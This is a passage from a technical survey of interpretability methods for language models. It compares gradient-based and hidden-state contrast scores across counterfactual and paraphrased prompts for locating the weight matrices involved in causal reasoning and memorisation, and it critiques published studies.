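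*Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) proves that in logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, the cosine similarity of two examples' loss gradients equals that of their inputs, with the sign reversed if the labels differ. Two similar images with opposite diagnoses therefore have nearly opposite gradients. An original prompt and its counterfactual are also similar by design.

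The effect isn't confined to the output matrix. If "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, the loss depends on the weights only through the difference between their logits. Changing the correct answer then reverses the sign of the cosine similarity at every matrix in the network. Let c be the similarity between the original and counterfactual gradients of the logit difference, and q that between the original and paraphrase gradients. The loss gives a contrast score of

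(1 + c) − (1 − q) = c + q

so the matrices that respond least to either edit come out on top. A matrix with c = 0.95 and q = 0.95 scores 1.90, while one that responds to the content, with c = 0.40 and q = 0.95, scores only 1.35.

### A fixed score

The remedy is to use the same score for every prompt, F = logit("Yes") − logit("No"), whichever answer is correct. The error at the two logits is then always (1, −1). In the example above, the gradients of the output matrix are identical for all three prompts and the contrast score is 0, as it should be. In general, the contrast score becomes q − c, so the two matrices in the last comparison get 0 and 0.55, which reverses their order.

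*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) took the gradient of the same kind of difference, the logit of the model's next token minus that of a chosen alternative. It took this gradient with respect to the input tokens, to find which words made the model prefer one to the other. For comparing prompts, F should not be defined as the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, because this swaps the two terms whenever the answer flips and brings the problem back.

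A fixed score such as the logit difference also keeps the model's confidence from scaling the gradient. The loss gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, so it shrinks 200-fold when the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.8 to 0.999. A Frobenius distance between the loss gradients of two prompts may then mostly measure a difference in confidence.

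Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, found a related problem when they compared loss gradients of film reviews. The dot product was almost always positive for two reviews with the same label, but for reviews with different labels it clustered around zero and was as likely to be positive as negative. Their analysis shows that it also shrinks quickly as the model becomes more confident. These results don't contradict the −1 in the example, because the reviews they paired were unrelated, whereas an original prompt and its counterfactual share most of their words.

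Even with the fixed score, the gradients depend partly on the answer. When a model correctly answers "No" to the counterfactual, its final hidden state is different, so the gradient of the output matrix changes even though the error doesn't. The crossed prompts described in the previous section are still needed to separate this change from an effect of the causal content.

### Size and scale

The Frobenius norm tends to give larger matrices larger distances, because it grows with the square root of the number of entries. Suppose an MLP matrix has 4,096 × 14,336 entries and a key matrix has 4,096 × 1,024. If the entries of their gradients change by similar amounts, the MLP matrix's distance is almost four times as large. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of entries, or by the norm of the original prompt's gradient, removes most of this effect of matrix size.

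Frobenius distance also has a less obvious problem with scale. Multiplying every weight in an up matrix by 10 and dividing every weight in the matching down matrix by 10 doesn't change the model's outputs. But it makes the up matrix's gradient ten times smaller and the down matrix's ten times larger. This could change how Frobenius distance ranks the two matrices, but it doesn't affect cosine distance.

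But cosine distance discards magnitude. A matrix whose gradient is close to zero for every prompt can get a large distance from a tiny change in direction or from rounding errors. Discarding magnitude also hurt results when Nguyen and colleagues looked for mislabelled training examples, which tend to have unusually large gradients. Cosine similarity did worse than their other class-based measures when they flagged 15% or more of the data. They suggest normalising only one of the two gradients. For ranking matrices, a simpler precaution is to use cosine distance but exclude any matrix whose gradients are negligible on all the prompts.

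### Averaging and noise

With many stories, a researcher can compute a contrast score for each one and then average the scores, or average the gradients first and compare the averages. Averaging the gradients first removes features peculiar to one story, but it can also remove the effect of interest. If the edit shifts a matrix's gradient by +v in one story and by −v in another, the shifts cancel in the average. Averaging the scores avoids this cancellation. However, random variation always adds to a distance, so the comparison is fair only if the counterfactual and the paraphrase are equally noisy.

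That condition fails if the gradients of several paraphrases are averaged but there is only one counterfactual. Suppose each new wording adds independent variation v to the squared Frobenius distance, and the causal content has no effect on the matrix. The squared distance from the original to one counterfactual is 2v, since both texts have their own wording. The squared distance to the average gradient of five paraphrases is v + v/5, or 1.2v. The matrix therefore gets a positive contrast of 0.8v even though the causal content doesn't affect it. This can be fixed by measuring the squared distance to each paraphrase separately and averaging the five results, or by writing five wordings of the counterfactual and averaging their gradients as well.

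### The cost of storing gradients

A full set of gradients is as large as the model. For a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number, that is 16 GB per prompt, and keeping the gradients for 1,000 stories in five versions each would take 80 TB. The simplest solution is to process one story at a time and keep only the distances. Zheng and colleagues had to score thousands of solutions during training and considered full gradients too computationally demanding, so they used only those of the output layer. This added less than 9% to the running time, but it can't be used to find matrices in other layers.

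Each gradient is a sum of outer products of input and error vectors, one per token, so a double sum over tokens gives the exact cosine similarity between two gradients without building either one. For a 30-token prompt and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this means storing about 246,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The saving disappears at 2,048 tokens, where the vectors take up as much space as the matrix.

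### Sensitivity to a weight and use of it

Because gradients are local, they don't measure how much the model relies on a weight. For example, a matrix whose weights are all zero adds nothing to the residual stream for any prompt, so ablating it would change nothing. Yet its gradient is xᵀδ, which can be large and can differ between prompts.

A weight can also have a zero gradient even though removing it would change the score. Suppose a score depends on a weight w as F = min(1, w), and w is 3. Small changes to w have no effect, so the gradient is zero, but setting w to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0. Computations with several routes to the same answer can behave like this, because each route looks unimportant while the others are working.

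Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding up the products gives a first estimate of the effect of zeroing the matrix. This estimate is correctly zero for the empty matrix. Multiplying a gradient by a difference in activations estimates the effect of activation patching instead. Neither product helps with the second example, because the gradient there is zero.

### Gradients of memorised paragraphs

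In an early study, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) used contrasting gradients to look for memorised text in GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with public training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 100-token paragraphs from that data. They counted 442 paragraphs as memorised because the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly, and another 12,422 as non-memorised because it got at most the first 10 of those tokens right.

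They treated each attention head's matrices separately, which gave 50 matrices in each of 12 layers. They scored each matrix by its largest absolute gradient entry, with the loss on the last 50 tokens as F, averaged separately over 50 memorised and 50 non-memorised paragraphs. Non-memorised paragraphs had larger gradients overall, as expected from their higher loss. Memorised ones had relatively more gradient in the lower layers, and the value matrix of one head in layer 1 stood out. Its size can't explain this, since an MLP matrix in this model has 48 times as many entries, and so many more chances of containing an extreme one.

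Stoehr and colleagues then combined the two kinds of paragraph in one objective, which raises the loss on a memorised paragraph while penalising any change from the model's original predictions on non-memorised ones. The same value matrix scored highest. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because at the original weights the predictions have not changed, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Unless the weights had already changed, the scores reflected only the memorised paragraphs.

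The penalty does matter once training begins. They updated only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps, and measured how many of the 50 tokens of the model's original continuation survived:

| Weights updated | Memorised paragraphs | Non-memorised paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.90 | 45.11 |
| 0.1% with the largest gradients | 26.75 | 45.84 |
| Random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 |

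Changing the selected weights worked as well as changing the whole model, while changing random ones barely affected the memorised paragraphs. But small changes affect the objective most in the weights with the largest gradients, so changing those weights should work better than changing random ones even if the memorised text is stored elsewhere. Stoehr and colleagues describe memorisation as spread over many layers and components, and their activation patching experiments pointed to other components.

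Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) consider the finding about the layer 1 head valid but unlikely to hold for memorisation in general. In *Guess or Recall?*, they trained image-recognition networks to classify memorised passages by the attention patterns of larger models. They found two groups of passages: those a model could largely guess from the opening, for example because of repetition, and those it had to recall. Lower layers mattered mainly for guessing, while recall relied on upper layers. A set of "causal" prompts could also mix different abilities.

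Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, also studied GPT-Neo 125M, using a fast approximation to activation patching. They found that 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, largely accounted for whether the model started on a memorised continuation. They found it easier to stop the model reciting memorised text than to make it recite, and contrast this with Stoehr and colleagues' finding that memorised paragraphs are hard to disrupt. They suggest that a small circuit triggers recitation and that the text itself is stored more widely.

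The two results conflict less than this implies, because one compares stopping recitation with starting it and the other compares memorised with non-memorised text. The small circuit also worked poorly when Lasy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros or averages, so it depends on their particular pairs of prompts. Still, a matrix that triggers recitation would be easy to confuse with one that stores the text in a gradient ranking, since the score can be sensitive to both.

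In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed attention heads that larger models didn't need for ordinary text prediction. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL cut the number of passages it recited from 5,540 to 473 and slightly improved its predictions on the benchmark used to choose the heads. Removing 558 heads chosen using another benchmark cut the number to 1,133. Removing 729 heads at random also stopped most recitation but ruined the model's predictions. They conclude that memorisation is distributed over the attention heads. The evidence is suggestive, but each selection included close to half the heads or more, so both could have included the same heads important for recitation.

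### Answers that follow long reasoning

Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which undermines a score based on the final logits. If the model has just written "so the alarm rang", the logit difference at the answer mostly depends on reading that sentence. The reasoning happened earlier, when the model generated those words, and a gradient can't pass backward through the choice of a word.

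*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Integrated Policy Gradient, which borrows an approach from reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to the same question, and each gets a reward, for example 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The method turns the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If three of five solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. If all five are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and don't distinguish between the solutions.

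The method then takes the gradient of the log-probability of every token the model wrote, multiplied by the advantage of that solution. A component scores highly if strengthening it makes the words of correct solutions more likely and those of wrong solutions less likely. For entry i of the hidden state at one layer, the score is

scoreᵢ = Σₜ (hₜᵢ − bₜᵢ) · average[ A · ∂ log P(tokenₜ) / ∂hₜᵢ ]

where A is the advantage and b is a baseline, normally zero. The average runs over several solutions and over ten steps between the baseline and the actual hidden state. Averaging along this path deals with the problem of flat gradients. In the example F = min(1, w), the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and zero after that, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by 3 gives 1, the true effect of removing the weight.

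Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They ranked features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features. Setting the top-ranked features to zero lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, but lowered a score on general instructions only slightly, from 12.1 to 10.8. Zeroing random features lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 59.8%. Strengthening the top entries of the hidden state itself raised accuracy to 65.8%, or to 64.6% when they ranked entries by the gradient at a single point rather than along the path.

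They also compared the top 5% of entries with those found by zeroing groups of entries and checking the answers. The overlap was 30.5%, compared with 6.4% for a random choice and 9.1% for an older path-based method without the rewards. This is a large improvement, but more than two-thirds of the entries still differ.

The method scores parts of the hidden state, but extending it to weight matrices is straightforward in principle. We can compute the same reward-weighted gradient with respect to each matrix, once for each version of the prompt, and compare the results as before. If the model ignores the edit and writes the same solutions to the original and counterfactual prompts, flipping the correct answer swaps the rewards of 0 and 1. All the advantages then change sign, and the gradients again have a cosine similarity of −1. Rewarding every solution that ends in "Yes", for all versions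 of the prompt, avoids this.

Such a comparison would also need paraphrases, which Li and colleagues didn't use because they were looking for components that help the model reach correct answers. These components can include anything that a correct solution requires. One of their top features was most active during multiplication, and another on the word "Therefore" before a final calculation. In a causal question, rewarding the right answer would select components like these along with any that follow the causal chain.

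## Comparing hidden states layer by layer

Hidden states allow a cheaper comparison than gradients. It needs only a forward pass, and there is no output score to choose, so a change in the correct answer can't reverse its sign. The researcher runs the original, counterfactual and paraphrased prompts through the model, picks a token that has the same role in all three, and records its hidden state after every layer. If h_o, h_c and h_p are the three states after one layer, then for that layer

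gap = cos(h_o, h_p) − cos(h_o, h_c)

This method uses the contrast score with cosine distance. The researcher averages the score over many stories, plots it against depth, and looks for layers where changing a story's content moves the hidden state further than changing its wording does. Several things other than causal reasoning can affect the plot.

### Which token to compare

An edit can't affect the hidden states of the tokens before it, so the comparison needs a token after both edits. In the valve question, the counterfactual edit comes after 17 words and the paraphrase edit after 12. At the 17th word, only the paraphrase edit could have changed the hidden state, so the gap would be negative regardless of how the model reasons about causes.

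The last token is usually the safest choice if all versions have the same length and end with the same instruction. The vector entering the first layer is then identical in every version, so any later difference must have come through attention. But the model also computes its answer at this token, so the researcher still needs the crossed prompts.

Mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all tokens, removes the need to match tokens. *LinguaMap* (2026) defends it for comparing languages, where the same sentence can have different numbers of tokens, but acknowledges that it hides differences between individual tokens. For edited prompts, pooling also brings back the problem of position. Suppose each word in the valve question is one token, all the vectors have the same length, and different vectors are perpendicular. The original and counterfactual share 17 of 23 vectors, so their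 averages have a cosine similarity of at least 17/23, or 0.74. The original and paraphrase are certain to share only 12, which guarantees a similarity of only 0.52. If all the other vectors differ, the gap is −0.22 solely because of where the edits are.

*Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (2026) looked for the layers most sensitive to correctness by comparing mean-pooled hidden states for 15 pairs of correct and incorrect inputs, such as water freezing at 0°C or at 4°C. The cosine distance rose steadily with depth, so the deepest layers ranked highest. However, the comparison included no paraphrases. Attention can spread the effect of any edit to more tokens as depth increases, so a harmless change of wording might produce the same pattern.

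### Why similarity can rise while the difference stays the same

Suppose that after layer 3 the original prompt's hidden state is (1, 0) and the counterfactual's is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. Later layers add (3, 3) to both, giving (4, 3) and (3, 4). The difference between the states is still (1, −1), but their cosine similarity is now 0.96. A plot of cosine similarity by layer would make it seem that the model had stopped distinguishing the two prompts.

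For two states of equal length r, the relation is

cos(h_o, h_c) = 1 − ‖h_o − h_c‖² / (2r²)

In the example, r grows from 1 to 5, so the same difference gives 1/25 of the cosine distance. The distance to the paraphrase and the gap shrink in the same way. A curve that peaks in the middle layers and then falls may therefore show only where the model starts adding large vectors that both prompts share.

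*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) argues for comparing hidden states by angle because the states grow with depth. This reasoning holds if later layers only lengthen each state without changing its direction, but not if they add a shared vector, which changes the angles between states.

The fall in cosine distance is meaningful because each block receives a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Rescaling the states to length 1 shrinks the difference in the example from 1.41 to 0.28, so it makes up less of the next block's input. But a matrix that responds strongly to the direction (1, −1) and does not respond to (1, 1) could still detect it.

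The same issue affects comparisons between neighbouring layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) calls layers "idle" if the hidden states before and after them have a cosine similarity above 0.95. A layer could still count as idle if it added a perpendicular vector almost a third as long as the hidden state it receives, which is large enough to encode the result of a causal inference.

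The similarity between the original prompt and its paraphrase also varies by layer. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that paraphrases had low similarity in early layers and high similarity in central ones. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote computer programs so that they were tokenized differently but did the same thing, and found that similarity was usually high in the middle layers and dropped at the last layer. A gap that opens in the middle layers may therefore come from the paraphrase becoming more similar to the original, while the counterfactual's similarity stays the same. Plotting both cosine similarities as well as the gap shows whether this is happening.

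### What each block adds

A better comparison uses the updates that the blocks add to the stream. Let a be the attention update and m the MLP update in one layer, and let d be the difference between the original and counterfactual states. Then

d_after = d_before + (a_o − a_c) + (m_o − m_c)

In the example both brackets are zero for the layers that add (3, 3), so those layers correctly get no credit. The contrast score for an MLP block is

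‖m_o − m_c‖ − ‖m_o − m_p‖

and the attention block has one of the same form.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) compared block outputs in a study of how models combine two tokens into one word. In 6,254 pairs of words with the same first token, the layer 1 attention outputs at the second token had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. As expected from such similar outputs, copying the attention output from one run into the other closed only 1% of the gap between successful and failed combinations, while copying the MLP output closed 53%.

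Measuring only whole layers can hide the separate effects of attention and the MLP. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) recorded the hidden states before attention, after attention and after the MLP in two models. At the layer of interest, attention raised the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the hidden states occupy, by an average of 5.4%. The MLP then lowered it by 6.6%, so a measurement of the whole layer would have shown little change.

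A single layer's update can also mislead, because the next layer may undo it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) counts a correction when the updates of two neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity below −0.1, and most of the corrections it found had similarities between −0.15 and −0.25. Updates on unrelated tokens had an average similarity of about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03. So it is worth checking that a difference added by one block survives the next few layers.

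Even this comparison leads only to a block, which contains three or four matrices. A hidden state contains the sum of everything that earlier blocks added, so on its own it can't identify a matrix. Comparing the outputs of individual matrices doesn't solve the problem. If a matrix W receives the inputs x_o and x_c, its outputs differ by

x_o W − x_c W = (x_o − x_c) W

A weight matrix can enlarge, shrink or rotate a difference between its inputs, but it can't create one. Once the edit has reached a token, most matrices there will produce different outputs because their inputs differ. Dividing the size of the output difference by the size of the input difference gives a rough measure of amplification, which one could compare between counterfactuals and paraphrases. Without this comparison, one has to use the gradients to choose between matrices in a block.

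### Directions that all prompts share

A cosine similarity of 0.85 means different things in different models. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the last hidden states of different prompts have an average similarity of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. If unrelated prompts have a similarity of 0.8, the gap between a paraphrase and a counterfactual can hardly exceed 0.2, so gaps from different models aren't comparable. Plotting the similarity of unrelated prompts at each layer gives a baseline for each model.

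Centring removes much of the shared part. For each layer, the researcher averages the hidden states of many unrelated prompts and subtracts this average from every state before computing cosines. If the average in the example is (3, 3), then (4, 3) and (3, 4) become (1, 0) and (0, 1) again, and their similarity is 0. The average has to come from a large separate set of prompts, because two vectors centred on their own average always point in opposite directions, which gives a cosine similarity of −1.

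Some tokens cause a more extreme version of this problem. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models it tested, the first token, whatever it is, develops massive activations, which are a few enormous entries in its hidden state. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these can make the token's hidden state hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. Suppose the first token has the same vector of length 1,000 in two prompts, and each prompt has 29 other token vectors of length 10, with all the vectors perpendicular to one another. The pooled vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.997 even though the prompts share nothing after the first token.

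In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared pairs of words and found that pooling over all tokens gave a similarity of about 1.000 for almost any pair, including random ones, because a single early token dominated the average. Cárdenas Piepereit fixed this by excluding special tokens and the first position.

Dropping the first token didn't make the cosines easy to interpret. The test included 12 pairs of synonyms with dissimilar spellings. At layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, their average similarity was 0.689, compared with 0.805 for the baseline of other pairs. Only one of the four models, Mistral-7B, gave synonyms a reliably higher similarity than the baseline at every layer tested. Twelve pairs of isolated words are a small sample, but the high baseline shows that some shared directions remain.

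Dropping the first token may not remove all the massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that full stops and newlines can also develop them. In the valve story, the full stop after "The valve was opened" is an obvious place to compare hidden states, because the model has just processed the whole edited sentence. But that full stop could have a massive activation too, so researchers should check the length of its hidden state before using it.

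Cárdenas Piepereit also found that large entries can distort more elaborate similarity measures. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities in two models, fell from 0.81–0.82 before the pair was trained to 0.013–0.015 after. A measure based only on which items were nearest neighbours gave a more plausible result, rising from 0.05–0.06 before training to 0.18–0.30 after.

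A ranking test can be used here too, counting the stories in which the paraphrase is closer to the original than the counterfactual is. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used such triplets, with a distractor that kept most of the original's words but changed its meaning, and found that errors caused by shared words persisted at every depth. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found a similar bias in nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. Sharing a word form raised similarity more than sharing a meaning did. The gap may therefore well be negative even when the model correctly represents the change in meaning.

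### Direction and distance

Straight-line distance, also called L2 distance, keeps the magnitude that cosine similarity discards. It handles the shared addition correctly but has a fault of its own:

| What later layers add | Resulting states | Cosine similarity | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (3, 3) to both | (4, 3) and (3, 4) | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| A copy of each state | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 | 2.83 |

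In the last row, the layers only double the existing hidden states, which also doubles the L2 distance between them. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so L2 distance will often be larger in late layers. Reporting both measures helps distinguish shared additions from scaling.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compared the two measures in a different setting. They recorded how much the hidden state changed from one token to the next while a model wrote a solution, and tested whether this predicted a correct answer. Their main measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The results for three Qwen3 reasoning models are below, with an added row for each dataset that reverses the sign of the cosine score:

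| Dataset and measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, L2 distance | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MATH-500, cosine similarity | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| MATH-500, cosine reversed | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K, L2 distance | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K, cosine similarity | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| GSM8K, cosine reversed | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The results don't support Furuya and Tanimura's conclusion that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement rather than its direction. Cosine similarity falls when a state changes more, so its AUROC should be below 0.5 if correct solutions involve more change. With the sign reversed, cosine similarity does slightly worse than L2 distance on MATH-500 and slightly better on GSM8K.

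On MATH-500, both measures reversed direction for the two models without reasoning training. Cosine similarity scored 0.69 and 0.68, and L2 distance scored 0.37 and 0.40, which is consistent with both largely tracking the same change. The study offers only loose guidance for comparing two prompts because it compared neighbouring tokens in a single run.

### Causal chains in English and Chinese

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted cosine similarity at each layer for causal stories. They wrote 400 three-step chains on eight everyday topics, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads". Each chain had an English and a Chinese version, plus a reordered version in each language that started with the final effect and ended with the cause. The model had to complete a sentence about the final result.

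Wang and colleagues' main model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 24 layers. It was correct on 91.0% of the English chains, 91.2% of the Chinese, 88.5% of the reordered English and 76.5% of the reordered Chinese. They compared hidden states at the last token of the chain, using only pairs in which the model got both versions right. English and Chinese chains in the same order were the most similar pair at most layers. Chinese and reordered Chinese chains were the least similar pair in the middle layers. In the final layers, all the pairs were fairly similar.

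They interpret the late convergence as a sign that the model forms equivalent causal representations once it reasons successfully, whatever the surface form. But the comparison includes no chains with a different meaning, so it can't show that the convergence depends on meaning. Chains about unrelated events might also converge, because late layers could add the same large vectors whenever a sentence has just ended and a similar question comes next.

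The low similarity of the reordered Chinese chains also has a simpler explanation. The normal chain ends with the aroma spreading and the reordered one with the toaster heating, so the states are compared just after the model has read about different events. Comparing the states at the end of the question would avoid this, since the question is the same for both orders. A version with the causes rearranged would provide the missing counterfactual.

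### Comparing differences between states

Subtracting one hidden state from another removes everything they share, including large vectors that later layers add to both. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) converts such differences into words with the model's output matrix. For one pair of prompts, each state alone gave mostly common function words, while the difference gave food words in one direction and animal words in the other. This result applies only to that pair, and the difference includes every way the two prompts differ.

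In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave models true and false statements, with an instruction either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, then computed the cosine similarity between the two resulting directions at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions were almost parallel in the early layers, began to separate at around layer 9, became perpendicular, and ended up nearly opposite.

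They summarised this rotation by the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second, so the maximum score is 2. The score was 1.447 for lying and 1.402 for a spatial task in which the model had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint. Both were far above the scores from randomly shuffled labels. Sycophancy, where the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion, scored 1.162, which was no higher than expected by chance (p = 0.632). Hallucination, meant as a control without rotation, had the lowest score, 0.881, but this was significant (p = 0.0003), so the evidence for a clean contrast between the tasks is weaker than it looks in the plots.

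The technique suits the crossed valve prompts (opened or shut, rang or silent). At the last token of each prompt, let

D_rang = h(opened, rang) − h(shut, rang)

D_silent = h(opened, silent) − h(shut, silent)

Suppose that changing the event from shut to opened adds a vector c, and changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" adds a vector b. Opening the valve makes the answer "Yes" to the first question and "No" to the second, so D_rang = c + b and D_silent = c − b. If b and c are perpendicular,

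cos(D_rang, D_silent) = (‖c‖² − ‖b‖²) / (‖c‖² + ‖b‖²)

The cosine is near 1 in layers where the state mainly holds what happened and near −1 in layers where it mainly holds the answer. If c is three times as long as b, the cosine is 0.8. Averaging each difference over many stories before computing the cosine reduces the effect of details specific to one story.

The same calculation suggests another explanation for the rotation in the lying experiment. Yang and colleagues describe it as the model retrieving a fact and then transforming it. But if the fact stays unchanged and later layers add an increasingly large vector for the answer, the cosine will also move from 1 towards −1, because lying reverses the answer. They found that replacing the outputs of a few attention heads changed both the answers and the rotation, but they note that this doesn't establish that the rotation causes the answers.

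### Holding the response fixed

When a model writes out its reasoning, two prompts soon lead to different texts whose tokens no longer correspond. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) solve this by taking the model's response to one prompt and running it through the model again after the other prompt. Because the response tokens are the same in both cases, they can compare the model's next-token probabilities at each position. They do this with the response to each prompt.

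Im and colleagues used moral dilemmas that people posted online, with or without a remark from the user that the poster was in the wrong. The remark lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They then trained a small network to edit the hidden states at a middle layer, so that a run with one prompt would behave like a run with the other. They trained one version to match the other run's next-token probabilities and a second to match its hidden states.

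The second version reproduced the hidden states better but the behaviour worse. In the DeepSeek model, it removed 20.4% of the difference in next-token probabilities, compared with 47.8% for the first version. In Gemma, it made the difference larger. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the first version could edit every token and the second could edit only the question and the response. Still, the Gemma result shows that making one hidden state more like another can make the outputs less alike. A model may also hold information that its answers don't reflect. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), simple classifiers could read the direction of causation from hidden states almost perfectly, while the models' yes/no answers stayed near chance.

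For the valve question, a fixed response would let researchers compare the original and counterfactual prompts throughout the reasoning. The most useful positions to compare are those before the conclusion, because after it the model can get the answer from the response itself.

Leaving out all punctuation and line breaks to avoid massive activations could discard part of the effect. Im and colleagues copied hidden states between runs at the question and at filler tokens, such as line breaks, indentation and, in the DeepSeek model, punctuation. This recovered 16.2% of the difference in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model. Across their tests, copying at the chosen tokens recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as copying at the same number of random ones. Comparing punctuation and line breaks one token at a time is safer than leaving them out, because a single huge vector then can't swamp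 the others.

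## Combining the scores into a shortlist of matrices

Hidden states give a contrast score for each layer or block, and gradients give one for each matrix. The simplest way to combine them is to keep the layers where the counterfactual changes the blocks' updates more than the paraphrase does, then rank the matrices in those layers by gradient contrast. In a model with 32 layers of seven matrices each, keeping eight layers leaves 56 of the 224 matrices to rank.

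Northeastern's *Week 5*, a set of interpretability course notes, recommends a similar order, starting with layers, then moving to finer components, and then testing the best candidates directly. But the notes choose layers by copying activations between runs and measuring the effect on the answer, which is stronger evidence than a distance between hidden states. In one set of tests in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, rewrites that preserved meaning sometimes changed the geometry of the hidden states more than edits that changed the meaning. A strict cut-off could therefore remove a layer that matters. It is safer to drop only layers that clearly show no contrast.

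If both scores favour the same matrix, that is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the scores partly measure the same change. A matrix's gradient depends partly on the hidden states that feed into it. If an edit reduces the similarity between the original and edited hidden states to 0.7 and leaves the backward error unchanged, the gradient distance is 0.3 solely because the hidden states changed.

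### An example with four matrices

The figures in this table are invented. The distances are cosine distances between gradients, averaged over many stories. The content-only version changes the causal content but keeps the answer "Yes".

| Matrix | Distance to counterfactual | Distance to paraphrase | Contrast | Distance to content-only version | Contrast with answer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
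| Layer 5, MLP down | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Layer 14, attention output | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Layer 20, MLP down | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Layer 27, MLP down | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

With only three prompts, the layer 27 matrix ranks first by a wide margin. It hardly responds to rewording and responds strongly to the counterfactual, which is the pattern the method is meant to find. But when the content changes and the answer stays the same, its gradient barely changes and its contrast falls from 0.80 to 0.04, so this matrix probably helps to write the answer.

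The layer 5 matrix has the third-largest distance to the counterfactual, but its distance to the paraphrase is almost as large, so subtracting the two removes it from the shortlist. The matrices in layers 14 and 20 remain, and they swap ranks when the answer is held fixed. The difference between 0.31 and 0.28 is small and may not hold in another sample of stories.

### A published method with all three prompts

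This procedure for ranking matrices combines published techniques. The closest complete method, from *CROP* (Li, He and Du, 2026), ranks the tokens of a response rather than matrices. *CROP* uses this ranking in distillation, where a small student model learns from a stronger teacher, to choose which tokens of the student's answers to train on.

The student writes a solution to a mathematics problem. The teacher then processes that same solution three times: after the original problem, after a paraphrase, and after a version with one condition changed. At each position t, the method compares the teacher's next-token probabilities:

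score(t) = JSD(original, counterfactual) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Training then uses only the highest-scoring 20% of tokens in each solution. A language model wrote the edited problems, and 16,594 of 17,398 remained after a separate check.

The resulting students averaged higher on four mathematics tests than those trained with any other method, by 1.43 points for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.96 for one with 4 billion. Reversing the ranking, so that training used the lowest-scoring tokens, lowered the score by 2.06 points, which suggests that the order matters. But a ranking by the counterfactual term alone might also beat its own reverse, so this comparison doesn't show whether subtracting the paraphrase term improves the ranking.

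Li and colleagues call the score a heuristic for ranking, not a measure of true relevance. For matrices too, a high score can come from leftover differences between the prompts, and a low score can mean that the teacher did not respond to a condition that matters.

### Multiplying the activation difference by the gradient

Another way to combine activations and gradients is to multiply them, which gives an estimate of what activation patching would show. To patch one activation, the researcher runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the activation's value a_o with its value a_c from the counterfactual run, and lets the later layers recompute. The effect is

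effect = F(a_c) − F(a_o)

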